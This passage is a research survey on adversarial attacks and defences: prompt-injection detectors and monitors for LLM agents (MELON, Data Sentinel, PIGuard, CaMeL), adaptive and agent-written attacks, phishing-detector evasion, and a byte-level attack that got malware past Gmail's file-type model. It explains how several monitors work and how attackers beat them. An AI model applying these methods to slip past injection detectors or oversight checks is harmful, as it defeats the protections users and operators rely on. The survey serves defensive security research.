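The search program did worse against GPT-5 Mini, a newer model. It succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The Spotlighting figure doesn't fit the conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second* that prompting defences don't improve robustness. The researchers expected a larger budget to raise these success rates but didn't test this.

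They likened the training defences to image classifiers trained on weak or fixed attacks. *SecPO* (2026) instead searches for new attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. On an 8-billion-weight model, two search attacks succeeded 89.1% and 84.6% of the time against the method behind MetaSecAlign, but only about 12% of the time against SecPO. Neither attack was used in training, and the model remained about as useful. The developers ran these tests themselves with general-purpose attacks, so an attack designed for SecPO might do better.

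### What is a secret worth?

Before text reaches the main model, Data Sentinel gives it to a second model, the detector, and tells the detector to repeat a secret key and ignore the text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that the detector followed instead. The attack on Data Sentinel used a language model that learned to write text that changed what the main model did without stopping the detector from repeating the key. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

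However, the attacker's training score included how likely the detector was to repeat the secret key. The attacker had also read the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence. The result shows that the hidden test can be beaten, but not how well an attacker would do without this help.

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the tool output rather than the user, so MELON flags that output. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

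Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with and without that knowledge, using an open model called Llama 3.3 70B:

| Attack | No defence | MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 35% | 23% |
| Search program that doesn't know about MELON | 100% | 76% |
| Search program with full knowledge of MELON | Not applicable | 95% |

The last two rows are the study's clearest measure of how much knowing about a defence helps an attacker, because the model, the defence and the type of attack are the same in both. Knowing about MELON raised the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points. MELON stopped 24% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it and 5% by one who did, so this knowledge removed about four-fifths of its protection.

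Unlike most oblivious attackers in the image studies, the attacker without that knowledge could try injections on the defended system and learn from the results, so it could find some that got past MELON without knowing why they worked. The 76% is therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker with only one try would do. The fixed attack, which scored 23%, is closer to that case, but it is also much weaker.

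The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of knowing that MELON runs the agent twice from the effect of knowing the hidden request, because the informed attacker knew both. An attacker who knew only that MELON runs the agent twice might succeed less than 95% of the time. The 19-point gap comes from one defence on one model, with a search program whose results vary a lot between runs. Since the uninformed attacker already succeeded 76% of the time, knowledge could have added at most 24 points. It might add more against a defence that is harder to beat by trial and error.

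### People who didn't know about the defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but the organisers didn't tell them that some agents had defences. The participants still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

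The study could compare the participants with the search program on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But the participants' 100% combines the efforts of hundreds of people, and only three of them tried all 29 scenarios. The best of those three succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

The share of attempts that succeeded was much lower. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it. That suggests MELON makes attacks harder for an uninformed person, even if someone eventually succeeds. These rates are unreliable, though, because many attempts came from beginners or from people resubmitting the same text. On another model, attacks appeared to succeed more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), and a filter is unlikely to have caused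 such a large increase.

### Attackers who learn from earlier replies

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the value of feedback directly. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the last. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles:

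| Defender | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

An attacker with 15 tries would do better by luck alone, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those with the same 15 tries but no record of them won none. The feedback therefore mattered more than the number of tries.

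The finished attacks were fairly specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences, 67.2% worked again on the same model, but only 11.8% worked on a different one. In another test, letting the defender remember earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

A defender can withhold some of this feedback, just as a service can withhold log-probabilities. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks worked less well when the attacker couldn't see the defender's reasoning. It also found that more capable attacker models succeeded more often, so a defence that passes tests now may fail as attacker models improve.

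Attacks on language models can also face a problem similar to a hidden gradient. A search program that never succeeds cannot tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one, much as gradient descent gets no direction from a flat loss curve. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence, tried an adaptive attack, but the attack's score stayed at zero for most of the models and defences tested. The paper says that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and claims only that its defence resists fixed attacks.

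Adding more layers doesn't necessarily help. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built and then broke a three-layer defence for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The first layer screens new documents, the second ranks them by how trustworthy they seem, and the third takes a vote among three language models. The defence cut the success rate of an attack that plants false documents from 79% to 1%. But when the attacker changed only the documents' formatting, the first layer missed all 500 and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without the defence. The vote didn't help because all three models had read the same false documents.

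### A cheaper attacker

Filters do better against attackers with smaller budgets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with an attacker who tries only six new injections for each goal. This attacker sees how often each one works but nothing else, and doesn't know which defence the agent has, if any. The table shows results for eight of the defences on an agent that uses GPT-4o-mini:

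| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack, but six tries were enough to get past it. It looks for sentences that read like commands, so it can miss an injection that looks like ordinary data. Even so, it nearly halved the success rate. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Their tests gave the attacker far more queries, detailed feedback and, for the filters, the filter's confidence scores. The next section covers whether real attackers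 have such resources.

When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker had concentrated on getting past the filter, and the injections that did so were less likely to make the agent follow them. This suggests that full knowledge doesn't always help an attacker as it did against MELON. It doesn't show that revealing the scores is safe, because a better attacker would have ignored them.

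### Limiting what an injection can do

The last four defences in the table don't rely mainly on recognising an attack. They limit what the agent can do, so that an injection may fool the model without causing any harm. CaMeL is the strictest:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information the program needs, but it can't use any tools.
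3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that breaks its rules. It might refuse to send money to an account number that came from an email, for example.

CaMeL doesn't depend on keeping its design secret. An attacker who knows exactly how it works still can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the attacker's text. Nasr and colleagues left out such designs because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios.

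Ma and colleagues found that attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time across five models. But agents with CaMeL completed 26% to 53% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without it. Some of that loss may be avoidable. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees what the tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. A developer can write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

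Progent lets an agent take only certain actions, and ROPE checks where sensitive information came from. Both interfered less with ordinary tasks on AgentDojo. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents with Progent completed less than 7% of their ordinary tasks. ROPE, whose developers include Ma, did better there. With ROPE, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of its tasks, compared with 46.7% without it, and attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time.

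A simpler limit can work when the defender knows exactly what has to stay private. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it.

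These designs have faced fewer attacks tailored to them than the filters have. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent against such an attack. Progent uses a language model to update its permissions, and the attack tries to trick that model into allowing a harmful action. Progent had reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

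The new attack was probably badly designed, since it did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the injection made the agent less likely to follow it. They describe the result as preliminary, tested one small model, and sell security tools of this kind. They note that limiting an agent's actions does not stop an injection that only makes the agent give its user a misleading summary. It also does not easily handle tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action, but an attacker can try to fool the user too.

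## What do real attackers know and do?

Tests of defences often give the attacker thousands of queries or the model's weights. A criminal who wants to get a phishing page past a filter may have neither, and may not need either. Since at least 2018, some researchers have argued that their field assumes an attacker who is too strong, or the wrong kind of attacker.

The best-known version of this argument is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included people from Meta and the security company Norton. They say that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

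### Pages that confused a phishing detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first looked in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Their paper first appeared in December 2022, so their search doesn't cover attacks since then.

They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector it was using. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small sample of the rest and found decades-old tricks. They concluded that most of the detector's failures came from natural changes that its developers could not have predicted.

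This is good evidence that simple methods work against a commercial detector. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker with gradients can keep altering an input until the model is confident in the wrong label, as Carlini and Wagner did by raising $\kappa$. The detector would pass such a page as legitimate without referring it to an expert. A finished page also doesn't show how its creator chose the changes.

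Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" They use the legal term "probatio diabolica", meaning something almost impossible to prove, and support research on the forensics of adversarial examples.

### A contest that rewarded few queries

Their other evidence about attackers is a 2021 contest, which CUJO AI describes in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). The security company, which supplied the detectors, gave participants the code of ten phishing pages. They had to get each page past seven detectors, each harder to fool than the last, without seeing inside any of them. The page had to look the same in a browser and get a phishing score below 0.1 from the detector. Each success earned a point, and ties went to whoever had used fewer queries.

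| Place | Points (out of 70) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, encoded each phishing page as a string of letters and digits. They mixed in Bible verses to make the characters look more like ordinary text, and a script rebuilt the page in the visitor's browser. Ryan Reeves, who came third, went down a list of popular websites until he found that all seven detectors accepted Adobe's home page. He then hid the phishing page inside a copy of that page. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both the team and Reeves relied only on their expertise. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about the system's internals.

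The contest shows that experts can beat a black-box detector with few queries and no gradients. It doesn't show that they would choose to work this way, because the scoring penalised attacks that need many queries. CUJO AI says this is why the Kaspersky team ruled out standard methods. Query counts also leave out the time people spend. Among the top four, the winners submitted their solution last and Reeves submitted first.

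### Attackers who don't fit the standard test

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained that papers on defences mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. One of the colleagues was Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented the one-step sign attack. The group wanted researchers to name at least one realistic situation that fits the rules their papers assume.

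One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, so the changes don't need to be invisible. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and neither fits within a perturbation budget of 8/255. The standard white-box test can therefore give an attacker more knowledge than a real one has, but less freedom to change the input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed systems.

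Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers had to choose a method before the defender built the model, the defender could collect examples of the attack and train on them. Some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke would do well in that case. Most research assumes instead that the defence is fixed first and the attacker responds to it. In practice the two sides may take turns, in which case speed matters to both.

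For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what access outsiders have to their systems. Outsiders generally either could query the model and see its outputs or had no access. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often too generous to attackers, and that black-box attacks in particular assume an impractical number of queries. But they found that all six types of attack they considered, including adversarial examples, were relevant in practice, and noted that some attacks need few queries.

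The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, personal contacts and online communities, so the participants may not represent industry as a whole. The main results also concern what outsiders could do rather than what attackers have done, though Grosse and colleagues cite earlier survey work in which practitioners reported evasion attacks.

Even an attacker who can send queries may learn little from them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers and mixes machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The response depends on several layers and doesn't come immediately, so an attacker running Square Attack would struggle to tell which change to a message had helped, and might not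 know that a model was involved.

### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic argument into a formula. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and making it robust lowers that by $z$. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. Leaving aside the extra cost of training, the robust model is then the better choice if

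$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm avoided because attacks now fail, and the right side is the harm from the extra ordinary mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z < Ap$. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the robust version would have to be at least 94.05% accurate, and few robust models lose so little accuracy.

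If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, then by the same formula the robust model can lose up to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. That is more than the average loss of 7.59 points that Bunzel measured for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The case against robust models therefore depends on how common and how harmful attacks are, and Raff and colleagues chose those values using their own judgement.

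They rate white-box attacks as impractical against an average company, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan could change the patient's record instead. They rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic, but recommend trying cheaper protections first. A company can require users to identify themselves, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its predictions.

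Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for some high-risk systems. They name governments and banks as likely targets, along with companies whose models other businesses build on. They also concede that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector".

### Why are there so few known cases?

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers carried out most of the eight to demonstrate a weakness. In one, they trained a surrogate of Proofpoint's spam filter, using information the filter added to emails, and then used the surrogate for a transfer attack. The clearest crime was in China, where fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition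 and obtained $77 million. Impersonating people this way doesn't require the recognition model's gradients.

Publications from 2025 and 2026 report similar findings. A 2025 study of Gmail, described below, says there are "very few cases" of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, still reported no concrete evidence of such attacks, and called white-box access to systems that detect network intrusions "highly unrealistic". Starov, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that attackers are using AI to automate their work and that phishing pages are becoming more varied, but this changes who writes the pages and doesn't involve gradients. None of these publications counts the incidents of 2025 and 2026, so they are only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

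Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "adversarial". *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues (again including Apruzzese), cites analyses of real phishing pages as evidence that adversarial evasion happens. The two claims are compatible, because a page that a phisher altered by hand to fool a detector is also adversarial.

Gradient attacks may be missing from the records because nobody notices them. When a malicious file gets past a company's filter, the company sees another missed file, and few companies would investigate how the attacker chose each byte. Companies also have little reason to publish what they find.

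Attackers may also have easier options. They can hide malware from antivirus software with widely available packing tools, which scramble a program's contents, so they don't need to attack the model mathematically. If this is the main reason for the lack of cases, that lack is weak evidence of what attackers would do once a system blocks the easier methods. Raff and colleagues expect companies to reach that point eventually.

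Attackers may also have had little to gain. Nobody makes money by getting a photograph classifier to label a dog as a truck. Agents that can send emails and make payments are more attractive targets, though people have broken defences for those by hand too. These explanations can all be true, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

Testing under an unrealistic threat model can also give misleading results if the attack is weak. elShehaby and Matrawy assumed white-box access even though it is unrealistic, reasoning that a model that holds up under harsh assumptions will do even better in practice. But they ran only standard gradient attacks, which a model can survive by hiding its gradients.

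### A public model inside Gmail

Gmail is a realistic example of a system that attackers know only in part. It checks attachments for malware, but running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow. A model called Magika helps identify each file's type so that Gmail can send a PDF, for example, to the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika's code and weights, but not the rest of the system. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, guessed that Gmail used the public version of Magika. They checked by sending files to Gmail and seeing whether it behaved as the public version would.

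An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else can get it sent to the wrong scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers adapted greedy coordinate gradient, the method that others had used to write attacks on language models:

1. Find bytes that can change without affecting what the file does, such as those in a comment.
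2. Use Magika's gradient to pick the bytes that matter most to its decision.
3. Try many replacement values and keep the one that most misleads Magika.
4. Repeat until Magika gives the wrong type.

Changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time when the files didn't have to keep working. For working files in seven common formats, it took 13 bytes. With no limit on bytes changed, the attack always succeeded.

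Getting malware through Gmail as a whole was harder. Gmail also looks at file extensions, so the researchers had to remove ".pdf" from the name before Magika's decision mattered. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had already missed and altered it to fool older file-type checks as well. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu. This shows that the attack is possible, but the 90% figure is for fooling Magika, not for getting past Gmail. On some computers, an attacker would also have to persuade the victim to open a file with no extension.

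Nasr and colleagues then tested what would happen if Google used a private version of Magika. They assumed the attacker knew the training method and could train surrogate models on similar data, but didn't have the private weights or other secrets.

| Gmail's version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public one | The weights | 10 | About 90% |
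| Retrained from a different random start | One surrogate | 10 | 35% |
| Reads input scrambled with a secret key | 512 surrogates | 50 | 20% |

Retraining alone helped only against an attacker with few surrogates. Fooling several surrogates at once made the attack more likely to transfer, and with enough of them it worked almost as well as a direct attack. Making the private model read different parts of the file also failed, because an attacker with thousands of surrogates succeeded over 90% of the time. The attacker could reduce the work by sending test files to find out roughly which parts the model read.

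Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files too much. Training against changes of 10 bytes lowered it from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that made larger changes than those used in training still succeeded nearly every time.

The version that Google adopted scrambles the input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. The private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can't train a surrogate that processes files in the same way. One round adds less than a microsecond per file, and more rounds significantly reduce accuracy.

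The figure of 20% at 50 bytes offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can change more bytes with almost no extra effort. Most common formats have room for over 1,000 free bytes near the beginning of the file. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bytes doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, and that even random changes can fool the model if they are large enough. They also found that an attacker who queries the private model directly does better than one who relies on surrogates. They claim only that having the public model should no longer help anyone attack the private one.

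### Does a slower attack count?

Athalye and colleagues gave defences no credit for making an attack take longer. They ran as many attack steps as they needed and called a defence broken if its accuracy collapsed. They said a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* takes the same approach to language models and assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power.

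Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so the purpose of a defence is to "raise the bar". Real attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources, and give up if it needs too many. A defence can therefore be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common.

Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini worked on both *The Attacker Moves Second* and the Gmail study, so the dispute doesn't divide researchers neatly into two camps. In the Gmail study, they and their colleagues say that defences should make attacks significantly more expensive, so that the model is no longer the weakest part of the system, even if it remains vulnerable in theory.

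Much of the conflict disappears once a developer says what a defence is supposed to do. If the developer claims 50% accuracy within a perturbation budget, then an attack that finds adversarial examples within that budget for more than half of the inputs refutes the claim, even if the attack is slow. This happened with k-winners-take-all. A developer who claims instead that a defence increases the resources an attack needs should say by how much, and for which attackers.

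Researchers rarely measure what attacks cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's work. The reported figures are sometimes low. For example, getting past the Blacklight defence takes few extra queries.

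It also matters how often the attacker has to repeat the work. Someone attacking Gmail could train 512 surrogates once and use them on any number of files, until Google changed its model. If queries help to disguise only one file, the attacker has to make new ones for the next. An extra day of computing could make spamming impractical if every attack required it, but would hardly matter if only the first did.

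Hiding gradients can make adversarial examples harder to compute, but that computation may also be only a small part of an attacker's costs. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues includes a security practitioner's comment that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common features, rather than computing an adversarial example.

### Attacks written by AI agents

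Adaptive attacks have mostly been expensive because they take an expert's time. AI agents could replace much of that time with computing that costs a few dollars. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers on their own. The agent received the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and had to produce adversarial examples. It counted as a success if these examples cut the defence's accuracy by more than half.

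The best agent on real research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025. It broke 11 of 51 defences. Carlini and colleagues had divided the work into four steps, which shows where it got stuck:

| Step | Defences for which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step sign attack | 13 |
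| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Old software caused many of the failures. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 defences that had been rewritten as clear teaching exercises, but only six on the real code.

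Hidden gradients caused most of the other trouble. The agents often couldn't find a smooth substitute for a step with no gradient. One wrote a substitute whose gradient was the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for an attack. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. Defences that experts could break with well-known techniques therefore stopped an attacker without that skill, which supports the argument that making attacks harder has some value.

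That protection may not last. The agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence, so its six successes on real code cost about $4.30 each, including the failures. These results date from March 2025. Models have become much better at programming since then, and the techniques the agents lacked have been public since 2018, so 11 out of 51 is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

A developer can run the same agents on a defence before releasing it, and can give them its code. Carlini and colleagues also gave their agents the code, so the benchmark measures how easily an agent can attack a defence whose code it can read. An agent attacking Gmail would first have to work out what the defence was, and the benchmark doesn't test that.

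## Is secrecy ever a fair part of a defence?

Nasr and colleagues published how Gmail's private version of Magika scrambles files, but Google keeps the key and the new weights secret. This split between a public design and a secret key comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote a shorter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: "The enemy knows the system being used."

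Kerckhoffs's principle still allows the users of a cipher to keep a key secret, which they can change if the enemy gets hold of it. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to defences against adversarial examples. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but they consider it unreasonable to assume that the design of a defence will stay secret, even if the attacker can't see inside the model.

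### Does the argument work for trained models?

The principle is based on three claims: designs leak, a leaked design is hard to replace, and hidden designs get too little scrutiny. Each applies a little differently to a trained model.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives two reasons why keeping a model secret adds little security. First, an insider can leak the model, or someone who owns a device that runs it can recover it from the software. Second, an attacker who can only send queries can train a surrogate on the answers, as Papernot and others did with MetaMind's classifier, so attacks may continue even if the exact weights stay secret for years. Papernot contrasts secrecy with differential privacy, which limits what a computation reveals about any one person's data and whose guarantees hold whatever the attacker knows.

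A leaked model is harder to replace than a leaked key. The company has to train again, and the new weights don't restore secrecy the way a new key does, because two networks trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika, an attacker with enough surrogates still did almost as well as before. Weights are in this way more like a cipher's design than its key. Training data is even harder to replace. Hall and colleagues point out that ordinary software keeps its design separate from the private data it handles, whereas a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data.

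The claim about scrutiny holds up well for defences. Because developers had published the designs of thermometer encoding, PixelDefend and k-winners-take-all, outsiders could find weaknesses that the developers' own tests had missed. Published code helps too, as it did when Dhillon and Carlini corrected the attack on stochastic activation pruning. When Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, only four came with complete code. But publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

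### Which secrets are fair?

Athalye and colleagues avoided the confusing terms "white-box" and "grey-box" by listing what a defender might reveal or withhold. Their list covers the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and data, any random numbers it uses when classifying, and whether the attacker can send queries and what the model returns. They thought that in a convincing threat model, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries.

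Carlini and colleagues proposed two tests for anything a defender keeps secret. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker should not be able to learn anything about it by sending queries. Random numbers pass both tests if they are drawn anew for each input and the attacker knows their distribution.

A fixed list of random numbers fails the second test. Suppose a defence always adds the same secret numbers to a classifier's three logits. If an attacker knows that a picture should produce 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and receives 2.3, 0.6 and 0.9, they can subtract to find the secret numbers, which are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.8.

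The table applies these rules to the main things a defender might hide:

| Secret | Can the defender replace it? | How might an attacker get round it? | Fair to rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random numbers | Yes, with every input | By averaging over many draws | Yes |
| A key | Yes, though it may require retraining | By learning about it from the answers, or by doing without it | Yes, if it passes both tests |
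| The weights | Only by retraining, and the new model makes similar mistakes | By training a surrogate | Only if the attacker can send queries |
| The training data | Rarely | By collecting similar data | Only if the attacker can send queries |
| The defence's design | Only by inventing another defence | By reading about it, guessing it or hearing of it from an insider | No |
| The defence's existence | No | By assuming that there is one | No |

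A defence can be weak even if its secret is fair. Random resizing draws new random numbers for every image, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it using expectation over transformation.

Carlini and colleagues are strictest about whether the attacker knows that a defence exists. They see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't. Carlini and Wagner tested such an attacker in 2017, but they regret not clearly explaining why they did so and ask researchers to stop citing their paper in support of that threat model.

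### Shuffling pixels with a secret key

Some developers have tried to build image classifiers that satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) compares its defence to an encryption algorithm in which only the keys are secret. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) says the key gives the defender an information advantage. Unlike fresh random numbers, the key stays the same during training and use, so the classifier only has to work with one key.

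MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, tested a defence that shuffles each picture:

1. Divide the picture into square blocks. A block of 4×4 pixels has 48 colour values.
2. Use the key to choose one random order for those 48 values.
3. Rearrange every block in that order.
4. Train a public classifier further on shuffled pictures, until it recognises them.

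The finished system shuffles each new picture in the same way before classifying it. Someone who has the key can still compute the gradients, because the shuffle is easy to reverse. The protection depends on classifiers with different keys making different mistakes, so that an attack computed with the wrong key won't transfer.

The attacker in these tests knows everything except the key and the finished weights. MaungMaung and colleagues tried attacking the public classifier directly. They also tried guessing a key, training a surrogate with it and attacking that. They trained some of the defended classifiers in full. For others they used LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition, in this case less than 2% as large. The table shows accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet pictures at a budget of 4/255:

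| Training | Block size | No attack | Attack on the public classifier | Attack with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4×4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full | 8×8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| Full | 16×16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4×4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8×8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16×16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The LoRA results show that a large number of possible keys is not enough to make a defence secure. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2020) counts $n!$ keys for a block with $n$ values to rearrange, or about $10^{61}$ for the 48 values in a 4×4 block and $10^{1884}$ for the 768 values in a 16×16 block. Yet the classifier with the most possible keys had the lowest accuracy. An attacker with the wrong key could still find pictures that fooled the classifier with the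 right one, whereas decrypting a good cipher with the wrong key produces gibberish. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully adapt the first layer to the shuffling, in which case classifiers with different keys would remain too similar.

The fully trained classifiers did much better, but at this budget the attack that used knowledge of the defence did worse than the one that ignored it. Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors treated a similar result as a sign of a badly designed attack. The attack also never queried the defended classifier. With queries, an attacker could train a surrogate on its outputs or run the Boundary Attack, neither of which requires the key. So the results are good evidence that the defence resists an attacker who can't send queries, but little evidence that it resists one who can.

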